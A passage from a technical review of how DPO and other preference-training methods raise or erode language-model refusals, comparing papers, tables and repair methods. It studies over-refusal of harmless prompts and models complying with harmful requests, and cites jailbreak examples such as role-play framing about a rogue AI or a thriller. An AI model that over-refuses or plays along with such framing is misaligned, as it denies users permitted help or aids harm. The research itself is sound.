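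Less training might also explain part of the filter's success. The filter kept 5% of the training set, or about 18 pairs, so if Razin and colleagues made a single pass over those too, the model got one update instead of 12. Training on 18 random pairs would have been a useful comparison, but they don't report one. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and beyond that refusals fell again. The low-scoring pairs were mostly those with one refusal and one non-refusal, so selecting such pairs directly might work as well as computing CHES. None of this training included harmless prompts, so the remedies may have increased over-refusal.

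Two papers give more support for the supervised term. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), plain DPO drives the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and adding the term keeps the chosen response's probability from falling. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training with a similar term largely prevented the probability of chosen responses from falling, though there was no run without the term for comparison.

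*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the similar pairs instead of discarding them. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each one makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into a single update. It was tested on general chat benchmarks, so its effect on refusals is unclear. The paper also says that the CHES filter removes pairs with low scores, when it actually removes those with high scores. A follow-up, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), develops the same idea.

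### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Later work gives stronger evidence that the probability of preferred responses falls than that models refuse less. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, treats displacement as a structural problem with the gradients of DPO and similar methods. But Razin and colleagues say they don't expect catastrophic displacement everywhere. In one counterexample, *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DPO to teach models to refuse requests that exploit connected software tools, and refusal rates rose, though only from at most 35% to at most 47%.

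The squeezing effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses in detail, is another explanation of where the probability goes. When training lowers the probability of one token, the softmax raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so a token at 90% gets a far bigger increase than one at 5%. If the rejected token was common, this frees enough probability for both likely and unlikely tokens to gain. If it was already very rare, almost no probability is freed, and the most likely token gains at the expense of everything else, including the chosen response. The effect gets stronger late in training, as rejected responses become rarer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured it in Pythia-410M on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data: the chosen responses lost 11.9 units of log probability and the rejected ones 26.4, while the model's most likely output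 gained 5.9.

I doubt that squeezing alone explains the SORRY-Bench result. It favours the responses a model is already most likely to give, and those models mostly refused, so I would expect it to make stock refusals more likely. A second reason for doubt is that the rejected responses were the model's own samples, so they were probably not rare at the start. Squeezing is a more plausible explanation for borderline prompts, where the SFT checkpoint is already more likely to answer than refuse.

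*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update from one pair changes the probability of related responses in others, and suggests this spillover as another cause of displacement. Refusals are especially prone to this spillover because many use the same words. A phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" may be in the chosen response for a harmful prompt and in the rejected response for several harmless ones. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that training against refusals of harmless prompts can also reduce refusals of harmful ones.

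### Does the chosen response matter most?

Razin and colleagues locate the problem in how the two responses relate to each other. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the rejected one has limited influence. Its central result describes the model that minimises the DPO loss:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

Here π_w and π_l are the probabilities of drawing response y as the chosen and the rejected response, respectively. Making the rejected responses worse mostly changes π_l for responses that are rare among the chosen ones. The ratio is already close to zero for those responses, so the final model barely changes.

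The experiments fit this. Starting from the Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, the researchers sorted responses to UltraFeedback prompts into five levels of quality. When they always used the worst response as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they always used the best response as the chosen one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as they varied the quality of the rejected response.

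*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses can be enough to improve a model. The experiment started from the same checkpoint as the official Tulu 3 model but took its chosen responses from a weak model with 3 billion parameters. The resulting model slightly outperformed Tulu 3, which was trained on much better chosen responses.

Neither paper measures refusals. The formula also makes the wrong prediction for the SORRY-Bench experiment, where refusals were more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected. According to the formula, the optimal model should therefore refuse more than before. The formula describes where training would end if the probability of each response could change independently, but in a real model, two similar refusals share most of the hidden vectors that training changes.

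### Who writes the responses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how the source of the responses affects safety. They took six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, fine-tuned them on general and safety data, and then ran DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. The prompts stayed the same while the source of the responses varied. For evaluation, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A cruder measure counted responses without any stock refusal phrase. These are averages over the six models:

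| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen, from the original dataset | Model's own | 57% | 86% |
| From a larger model | Model's own | 55% | 85% |
| From GPT-4o | Model's own | 54% | 77% |
| Best of six similar-sized models | Worst of the same | 28% | 63% |
| Human-chosen, from the original dataset | Original rejected response | 26% | 74% |
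| Best of eleven models | Worst of the same | 22% | 36% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14% | 54% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses. On general benchmarks, the choice of source made almost no difference.

GPT-4o judged the models trained on their own responses to be the safest, yet more than half of these models' responses contained no stock refusal, compared with 36% for models trained on the pool of eleven. Many of their safe responses must have been refusals in unusual wording, deflections or vague answers. The results table has no row for the SFT checkpoints, so it doesn't show which sources made a model less safe than it was before preference training.

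The two rows with human-chosen responses have the same prompts and chosen responses and differ only in the rejected ones, yet the attack rate is 57% in one and 26% in the other. So the rejected response can matter a great deal for safety, contrary to what *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found on general benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognise which model wrote a response. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one, a simple linear classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly, and the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. A model can achieve that by imitating GPT-4o's style while learning little about safety. Across all the datasets, attack rates were lowest when chosen and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate. Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the features responsible.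 Matching the responses' lengths, removing formatting and matching their relevance to the prompt changed an attack rate of 51% to 49%, 60% and 53% respectively. With 100 test prompts, all of these differences could be due to chance.

This appears to contradict Razin and colleagues, whose models lost refusals when trained on their own responses and kept them when trained on other models' responses. But in the pairs written by other models, both the preferred and rejected responses came from a variety of models, so preferred responses were distinguished by refusing rather than by which model wrote them. The pairs a model generated itself usually contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues' models had only basic safety training and may have produced more unsafe responses for the reward model to reject. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025)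 also finds that the most useful source of responses changes as alignment proceeds. Training a model on its own responses may therefore work well while it still often complies with harmful requests, and become risky once nearly every pair consists of two refusals.

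## How other objectives and training orders treat refusal

When two training methods leave a model with different refusal rates, the cause may be the loss, the data or both. Researchers need to train from the same checkpoint on the same pairs to isolate the effect of the loss, and change only the labels to isolate the effect of the data. Few published comparisons fully isolate either effect.

### The same pairs under different losses

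Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, come close to the first design. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on ordinary instructions, then trained that SFT checkpoint further with four methods. All four used the same mixture of general preference data and about 10,800 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe response. Besides DPO, the methods were:

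- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which treats each response as desirable or undesirable on its own and so doesn't need pairs;
- ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), which combines supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a term that raises their odds over the rejected ones, and has no reference model;
- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores the model's own new responses with a reward model trained on the same pairs.

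They also tried the reward model without any further training of the assistant, by generating 16 responses from the SFT checkpoint and keeping the one with the highest score. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, according to a Llama-3.1-70B judge:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
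| Best of 16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The methods differ most on the two test sets not used in training. Picking the best of 16 responses helped little, probably because the SFT checkpoint refused so rarely that often none of them was safe.

The ranking doesn't hold for Qwen2, though. The model trained with KTO gave harmful answers to 17% of BeaverTails requests and 16% of DataAdvisor requests, while the one trained with DPO gave them to 42% of each. Training settings may explain some of the differences. For LLaMA-7B, Janiak and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for KTO, and a higher beta holds the model closer to the reference. The results therefore don't support a general claim that one of these losses is safer than another.

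Two of the comparisons also changed the data. PPO learns from responses that the model writes during training, which the other methods don't use. The SFT checkpoint was trained without safety examples, so the gap between it and DPO reflects changes in both the loss and the data. A fair test of supervised fine-tuning would train the same checkpoint on the safe responses from the same pairs.

False refusals were rare, at 2.2% or less for every trained LLaMA model in these tests, but the prompts were ordinary instructions, not harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. False refusals rose steeply when PPO moved the model further from its starting point, so Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to limit that drift.

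The experiment also starts from a model that seldom refused, so it shows how well each method teaches refusals. This may differ from how well each method preserves refusals a model already has.

### Separating the refusal from the harmful answer

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse the gradient of the DPO loss and argue that the loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. When the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer, the same weight scales the gradient terms for both, so the model can reduce the loss by making the harmful answer less likely without making the refusal more likely.

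Suppose beta is 0.1 and the log probability of a 400-token harmful answer falls by 50, or 0.125 per token, while that of the refusal stays the same. The reward margin is now 5, and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. The pair now has little further effect on training, even though the refusal is no more likely than before. The model has learned to avoid that particular harmful answer but may still write a different one.

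Zhao and colleagues replace the single comparison with two terms:

- a refusal term, which raises the probability of the refusal directly, including when the text so far already contains the start of a harmful answer;
- an unlearning term, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer.

Because the terms are separate, lowering the probability of the harmful answer no longer weakens the training signal for the refusal. The refusal term resembles the supervised term that prevented likelihood displacement in the SORRY-Bench experiment, but it also teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. Ordinary preference pairs don't teach this, since their refusals nearly always begin at the first word.

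In tests, the two-term loss made models more resistant to several kinds of attack on their safety training, and giving extra weight to the most important words in a refusal improved resistance further. Resisting these attacks is harder than refusing a plain harmful request, so the tests don't show how much ordinary refusal models would have lost under DPO. Neither term trains the model to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a developer who uses this loss has to check over-refusal separately.

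The method in *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a constraint for each unsafe prompt and only raises the probability of refusing, so it trains without pairing each refusal with a rejected response.

### Adding safety labels to the preference loss

Another approach keeps DPO but adds information about safety. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, assume that each pair has a label for which response is more helpful and that each response has a label of safe or unsafe. The method first edits the pairs:

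| More helpful response | Other response | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the label |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the label and adds a margin |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the label and adds a margin |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

Now take a harmful prompt where raters found the harmful answer more helpful than the refusal. Writing R for a response's implicit reward, the two losses on this pair are:

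- DPO: −log σ(R_answer − R_refusal)
- SafeDPO: −log σ(R_refusal − R_answer − Δ)

The swap reverses the direction of the update, while the safety margin, Δ, affects only the update's strength. In the main experiments, beta was 0.1 and Δ was 10. At the start of training, this pair has a weight of almost 1 instead of the usual 0.5. When the refusal's reward is 5 above the answer's, the pair's weight is still 0.993, compared with 0.007 without the margin.

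This can determine how the model responds to prompts outside the training data. In the invented audit dataset, relabelling all 90 bad pairs still left a slight pull towards answering a new harmful prompt (135 − 140 = −5). Doubling the initial weight of the harmful pairs changes this to 270 − 140 = 130, so the first update favours refusing.

The margin looks like an arbitrary addition, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, show that it follows from subtracting a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response. With that penalty, the odds formula for a refusal and a harmful answer becomes:

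new odds of refusing = old odds × [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β) × e^(C/β)

Here α is again the share of raters who prefer the refusal. In the earlier example with a beta of 0.1, where the refusal rate fell from 90% to 13.5%, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the raters' preference and leave the refusal rate at 90%. A penalty of 0.5 would raise it to 96%.

The same derivation explains the edits to the pairs. If the penalty is larger than any difference in helpfulness, a safe response always ranks above an unsafe one, so the labels are swapped when the unsafe response was preferred. If both responses are unsafe, the ideal model would give neither, so their order hardly matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that putting a very large penalty straight into the loss makes training unstable, which is a practical reason to swap labels and use a moderate margin instead. Kim and colleagues also found that a margin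 of 50 made the model less helpful.

### The labels did more than the loss

The experiments in *SafeDPO* also separate the effect of the objective from that of the data better than most. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from one SFT checkpoint on several versions of the same PKU-SafeRLHF data, with and without the margin. These are the shares of responses that a separate scoring model classed as safe:

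| Labels | No margin | Margin of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful response chosen | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| More harmless response chosen | 76.8% | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO's edited labels | – | 97.2% |

Changing the loss (across a row) changed the share of safe responses by 12 to 17 points. With the margin fixed at 10, replacing the helpfulness labels with SafeDPO's (down a column) raised it by 46 points. SafeDPO's labels also produced a high share of safe responses without the margin, though Kim and colleagues show that result only in a graph.

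The second and fourth rows differ only in what happens to pairs where raters preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Deleting those pairs gave 62.1% safe responses, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses gave 97.2%. This suggests that if a developer finds votes against warranted refusals, deleting them would recover only part of the safety that relabelling them could.

The margin can't correct bad labels. If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one safe, the margin enters the gradient with the opposite sign, and the pair's initial weight falls to about 0.00005, which is much like deleting the pair. Swapping the labels instead turns the pair into an example of refusing.

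### The cost in over-refusal

Those figures all come from a dataset full of harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues also ran XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Their comparison included Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with separate models to score helpfulness and harm, and SACPO, which trains on helpfulness and safety in successive stages. P-SACPO is a variant of SACPO.

| Method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
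|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful response chosen | 0% | 14.5% |
| Same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, more harmless response chosen | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO eliminated harmful compliance on this test but refused three times as many safe prompts as DPO with harmlessness labels. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to a rule that excludes unsafe responses completely, which makes the model cautious about anything that resembles them. The weights on the training pairs suggest this happens because harmless pairs lose influence as the model learns them, while the margin keeps harmful pairs near full strength, and updates from the harmful pairs also affect similar prompts.

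SafeDPO has a much lower threshold for refusing than the other methods, but it also seems to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones at least as well as they do. If safe responses to unsafe prompts count as refusals, discrimination (d′) is about 2.7 for DPO with harmlessness labels and about 3.3 for P-SACPO. SafeDPO's score of 200 out of 200 doesn't give an exact d′, but even if its true rate were only 98.5%, its d′ would also be about 3.3.

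Not every row isolates the effect of the loss. The SACPO models were checkpoints their developers had released, so their training may have differed in other ways. The results also depend on the scoring model. Safe RLHF got 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3 when the scorers closely resembled the ones Safe RLHF trains against. Safe RLHF's advantage disappeared with independent scorers.

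Some newer methods address over-refusal in the training objective. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. The reward prioritises safety on harmful prompts. On harmless ones, it also depends on usefulness and honesty, and it takes a minimum over scores so that a safe but useless refusal earns little. The penalty for drifting from the reference model applies only to harmless prompts, so the model is free to change its behaviour on harmful ones.

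### A separate margin for each kind of harm

A single margin can hide uneven results. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of 900 requests about violence and 30% of 100 requests about drugs. Its overall rate is a fairly low 3.9%, so a margin set by that average would do little to reduce harmful answers about drugs.

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, give each harm category its own margin and adjust it during training. In SafeDPO's notation, the idea for a refusal-compliance pair in category k is roughly:

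−log σ(R_refusal − R_answer − Δ_k)

Δ_k rises while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and falls once the model improves. In the example, the drug pairs would keep a large margin after the violence pairs had lost most of theirs. This might also limit over-refusal, because the method stops training the model to refuse more in categories where it already refuses reliably.

*Cat-DPO* reports tests on two models against six other preference-training methods. Average helpfulness and harmlessness both improved, and the gap between the best and worst categories narrowed. The evidence on over-refusal is thin. A public benchmark listing gives Cat-DPO a compliance rate of 77.5% on XSTest. It is unclear from the listing whether that rate covers only the safe prompts. If it does, the model failed to comply with more than a fifth of them. An average could also hide differences between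 categories, since a category with a large margin may gain unwarranted refusals along with warranted ones. Checking for this requires testing every category with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Safety training first, helpfulness training second

When Plaut trained tool-using agents for safety and then for helpfulness, most of the safety gains survived. He had expected the later training to largely overwrite the earlier training, leaving the agents close to ones trained only for helpfulness.

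He trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using half of the 144 tasks for training and half for testing. Every model had already been through its developer's safety training, yet all four scored poorly on safety at the start, because they usually acted at once instead of checking details first. He therefore gave them safety training of his own, then trained the results on helpfulness. He also trained the same starting models on helpfulness alone, and measured how much of the safety gain persisted:

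persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A value of 1 means that the helpfulness stage did not reduce safety, and 0 means that it removed all the safety gained in the safety stage. The average was 0.84 with a beta of either 0.05 or 0.1. Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

In the reverse order, with safety training second, safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gains, with average persistence of 0.11 and 0.04. The penalty for moving away from the reference model can't explain the difference between the two orders, because each stage had the same kind of penalty, measured from the model at the start of that stage.

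The labels may explain part of the persistence. Among the attempts in the training data, helpfulness scores had almost no correlation with safety scores (R² = 0.01), so the helpfulness labels didn't systematically reward unsafe behaviour. Chatbot Arena votes, by contrast, strongly favour answers over refusals. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because training on the safety labels, which were just as uncorrelated with helpfulness, still removed the helpfulness gains.

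Across all the training configurations, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). The model trained on both at once fell on the same line. The data contained strategies that could earn full marks on both measures, such as using the tools to gather information before acting. The models didn't learn these reliably, although the combined dataset was also much smaller than the others. Training seems to have changed how readily the models act more than it improved their ability to tell risky actions from safe ones.

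These results count against the idea that any helpfulness training erodes safety, but they don't contradict the loss of refusals that Lu and colleagues measured in OLMo 2. Most of Plaut's tasks were legitimate requests, where safe behaviour usually meant asking for a missing detail or confirming a risky step. A model could keep doing this and still refuse fewer harmful requests. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case it would have done little to erode the safety gains.

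## Predicting from the dataset what DPO will change

Counting refusal-compliance pairs helps only an auditor who already suspects that refusals are the problem. Bhalla and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require this suspicion. Before preference training, they run both responses of every pair through the SFT checkpoint and record which of the model's internal features are more active on the chosen response than on the rejected one. They use those differences to predict what DPO will strengthen or weaken.

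Bhalla and colleagues run most of their tests on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models. Many of the pairs come from the delta learning approach described earlier, which relies on a gap in quality between two models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that in the version of Dolci for reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the model's scores on every task, while training it to prefer them to the weak responses raised its scores in maths and coding. The useful information was in the contrast between the two responses, which Bhalla and colleagues also measure.

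This recipe may explain how labels that favour answers over refusals get into a dataset. If the small model refuses a request and the large one answers it, the answer becomes the chosen response, whatever the request was. The version of the dataset that Bhalla and colleagues used also contains pairs ranked by a judge model, so the recipe can't explain every such label.

### From feature activity to a prediction

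A sparse autoencoder supplies the features, as in Movva and colleagues' work, but its input is the activity inside the model that DPO will train, not an embedding of the text. It has about 65,000 features. The method then has five steps:

1. For each pair, measure how often each feature is active in each response, as a share of the response's tokens.
2. Cluster the features that tend to be active on the same texts. This gave 814 clusters, each of which roughly represents a concept, such as refusing or discussing religion.
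3. Group the pairs by which concepts appear in either response, ignoring which response is the chosen one. This gave 512 groups, with a median of 401 pairs.
4. For each pair and feature cluster, calculate how much more the cluster appears in the chosen response than in the rejected one.
5. For each group, compare the average of that difference with the average over the rest of the dataset.

In step 4, a feature counts as present if it is active on more than 1% of a response's tokens. It scores +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if it is present only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Let u(i, m) be the average score of the features in cluster m for pair i. The result of step 5 for group k is then:

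Δ(k, m) = average of u(i, m) inside group k − average of u(i, m) outside it

Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features. In a pair where the model's answer beat a refusal, eight appear only in the rejected response, one appears in both responses and one in neither, so u is −0.8. If u averages −0.30 over a group of pairs about fictional crimes and −0.03 over all other pairs, Δ is −0.27, which means the labels count against refusing much more in that group than elsewhere.

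In step 3, the researchers group the pairs without using the preference labels, because otherwise the test would be circular. If the groups depended on which response was chosen, a difference between chosen and rejected responses within a group would only reflect how the researchers had formed it. Two pairs about graphic violence therefore belong in the same group even if the refusal was chosen in one and rejected in the other.

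Comparing the group with the rest of the data removes differences that aren't specific to the group. For instance, if chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones, many features will appear in them more often. But if labels disfavoured refusals equally in every group, the subtraction would remove that difference too, and Δ would be about zero everywhere. An auditor should therefore also check the averages before subtraction.

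The 814 feature clusters and 512 groups give more than 400,000 combinations to test, and some will show large effects by chance. Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and keep a combination only if Δ has the same sign in both halves. This filter is weak on its own, because a combination with no real effect would pass about half the time. They also rank the combinations by the smaller of the effects in the two halves, which does more to lower the rank of chance findings.

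### Why the prompt matters

Refusals can lose most comparisons overall even when every label on a harmful prompt favours refusing, as the invented audit dataset showed. Averaging feature differences separately for harmful and harmless prompts can therefore show whether the labels favour refusals in the right places, which a single average over the whole dataset can't do.

The same split can reveal over-refusal. If refusal features are more common in the chosen responses to ordinary requests for advice than in the rejected ones, training will probably make the model refuse such requests more often, even if the average over the whole dataset looks like a sensible safety signal.

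Bhalla and colleagues therefore have a second version that starts from the prompts. It clusters features that are active on the same prompts, and separately clusters features whose differences between chosen and rejected responses vary together across pairs. For each prompt cluster, it selects the pairs whose prompts express that cluster most strongly, then applies the same inside-minus-outside formula to the response differences, this time measured in standard deviations. Each result is a hypothesis of the form "on prompts like these, training will move responses in this direction".

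A language model writes a short description of each cluster, but an auditor still has to read the examples and decide whether the model being trained should refuse such prompts.

### How well the predictions held

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and then on its preference pairs. They had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster changed. The version that starts from response features predicted 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), while the version that starts from prompts predicted 58% (R² = 0.58).

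An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a prediction made before training, but it covers one model, one dataset and prompts that were in the training data. The method also uses the same kind of features to make the prediction and to measure the result. A developer therefore still needs benchmarks to find out how many percentage points the refusal rate will fall on new prompts. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where the research took place, argues that the method is better than having a language model read the dataset, because a model reading the data has to guess what the trained model will learn. That may be true, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

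The gap between 0.9 and 0.58 probably reflects how rare many of the prompt clusters are. Concepts such as formatting and stock refusal phrases occur throughout the dataset, while a typical prompt cluster covers around 0.1% of it, or 260 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues note that such a small cluster may not noticeably change the model's behaviour. With batches of 128 pairs, the size in one of their training recipes, a pair from the cluster appears about once in eight updates. Between appearances, the model trains on roughly 1,000 other pairs, which change the same weights and may push its responses to these prompts in another direction. The prediction is also noisier, since an average over 260 pairs has a standard error about 30 times as large as one over 260,000.

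Some changes may not be visible in the dataset's responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with users from preference data that is neutral on the subject. The experiments pair chosen responses from a larger Qwen3 model with rejected ones from a smaller model, much as Dolci does. If a model can pick up a tendency to comply in the same way, an auditor who reads only the responses would miss it. A method based on the model's internal activity might detect it, but nobody seems to have tested that.

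### What DPO on Dolci did to refusals

The method flagged groups of pairs in Dolci whose labels favour complying with unsafe requests. Many of the prompts use a fictional setting as an excuse. In an example from Goodfire, the prompt describes a world without ethics and tells the model to play a rogue AI that has to find a drug dealer. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses.

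The trained model behaved as predicted. One test prompt was a question about illegally converting a handgun to fully automatic fire, supposedly for a thriller. The SFT checkpoint refused and suggested something else, while the DPO model accepted the premise and tried to help.

Bhalla and colleagues then compared SFT and DPO checkpoints on standard benchmarks. In the table below, the first measure is the share of harmful responses, averaged over several sets of harmful requests, many of them jailbreaks that use tricks such as role-play to get around safety training. The second is the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model did not comply with. The third is average accuracy on 17 maths and reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the SFT figure and then the DPO figure.

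| Model | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% → 21.7% | 11.2% → 1.2% | 40.4% → 43.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% → 13.2% | 10.4% → 2.0% | 54.1% → 62.9% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% → 14.3% | 10.0% → 0% | 58.8% → 69.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% → 19.7% | 11.6% → 2.4% | 50.7% → 62.3% |

The first three models used Dolci, but the 70-billion-parameter model used the older Tulu 3 data, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci. The increase in harmful responses for OLMo 3 7B is small enough that another training run might not reproduce it, although Latif and colleagues also found that DPO made this model slightly less safe.

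DPO made all four models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless prompts. In signal detection terms, it seems to have raised their threshold for refusing without making them worse at discriminating between the two. If every non-harmful response to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal, the threshold rose by 0.4 to 0.7 in three of the models, and discrimination rose too (from 2.2 to 3.0 in Llama, for example). The fourth model refused no harmless prompts after DPO, so its values can't be calculated. These estimates are rough because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks and a response can be harmless without being a refusal.

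A developer who looked only at the harmless prompts and the accuracy scores would see a large improvement in every model.

### Filtering, reward shaping and steering

Bhalla and colleagues tried three ways to keep the gains in accuracy without losing the refusals. All three use a refusal direction, which is the SFT checkpoint's average internal vector at the end of harmful prompts minus its average at the end of harmless ones. Each response gets a refusal score based on how far its internal vectors point in that direction. None of the three methods uses the clusters from the audit, so their success doesn't directly confirm that the audit found the right groups of pairs.

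Example filtering deletes the pairs in which the rejected response looks most like a refusal compared with the chosen one. Deleting 5% of the data, or about 13,000 pairs in Dolci, gave the best results.

Reward shaping keeps every pair but changes the loss. If m is DPO's reward margin, and s_w and s_l are the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss becomes:

loss = −log σ(m + λ(s_w − s_l)), with λ negative

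With λ = −2, a pair whose chosen response scores −1 (compliance) and whose rejected response scores +1 (refusal) gets an added term of +4, so its gradient weight at the start of training is 0.02 instead of 0.5. The weight is small, as it would be if the model had already learned to prefer compliance on this pair. If the refusal is the chosen response, the term is −4 and the weight is 0.98. The added term works much like SafeDPO's safety margin, but its strength varies from pair to pair, and the scores come from the model's own activity instead of safety labels. Unlike SafeDPO, this method never swaps a label.

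Activation steering changes the model's internal vectors during training. The first version steered the model away from refusing while it processed chosen responses that resembled refusals. To fit those responses, the model had to learn a stronger tendency to refuse, which should remain once the steering is removed.

The table gives the share of harmful responses followed by the share of harmless prompts refused:

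| Model | Plain DPO | Example filtering | Activation steering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% / 1.2% | 15.6% / 4.0% | 5.9% / 18.0% | 4.0% / 15.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13.2% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 6.8% | 9.4% / 8.4% | 1.4% / 19.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 14.3% / 0% | 5.1% / 2.4% | 11.6% / 0.4% | 3.4% / 3.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 19.7% / 2.4% | 5.0% / 6.0% | 17.9% / 1.6% | 0.3% / 14.4% |

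Accuracy stayed within about a point of plain DPO's in every case, so none of the repairs lost much of the improvement. For the two smaller models, these results are the best of twelve settings for steering, four for reward shaping and three for filtering, so they probably make all three methods look somewhat better than they are.

Steering worked well on Llama but did little for the two largest models. Bhalla and colleagues found that the refusal direction had less influence on the model's behaviour after this training, which suggests that the model had learned to work around the steering. They got better results by steering the model towards refusing while it processed rejected responses. The model should then learn to disfavour refusals mainly while being steered, so less of what it learns carries over to normal use. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this method reduced harmful responses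 to 8.8%, and the model refused only 1.2% of harmless prompts.

### Why reward shaping reduced harmful responses most

Filtering can only remove training signal, so after it removes the pairs that penalise refusing, the remaining data may contain little that rewards refusing. Reward shaping also gives more weight to pairs in which the refusal was preferred, so it can make a model refuse more than the data alone would. A developer can adjust the effect by changing λ, and the model isn't trained with altered internal vectors that it might learn to counteract.

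Bhalla and colleagues describe reward shaping as the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. Their WildJailbreak results don't fit that description well. In three of the four models, DPO reduced refusals of harmless prompts below their level at the SFT checkpoint, but reward shaping raised them above it.

In Llama, filtering left 15.6% harmful responses and 4.0% refusals of harmless prompts, while reward shaping left 4.0% harmful responses and 15.6% such refusals. By the same rough calculation as before, the two methods discriminate equally well in Llama (about 2.8), OLMo 3 7B (3.1) and OLMo 3.1 32B (3.6). In these three models they differ only in the threshold for refusing, with reward shaping producing the more cautious model. In the 70-billion-parameter model, reward shaping also discriminated better (3.8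 against 3.2).

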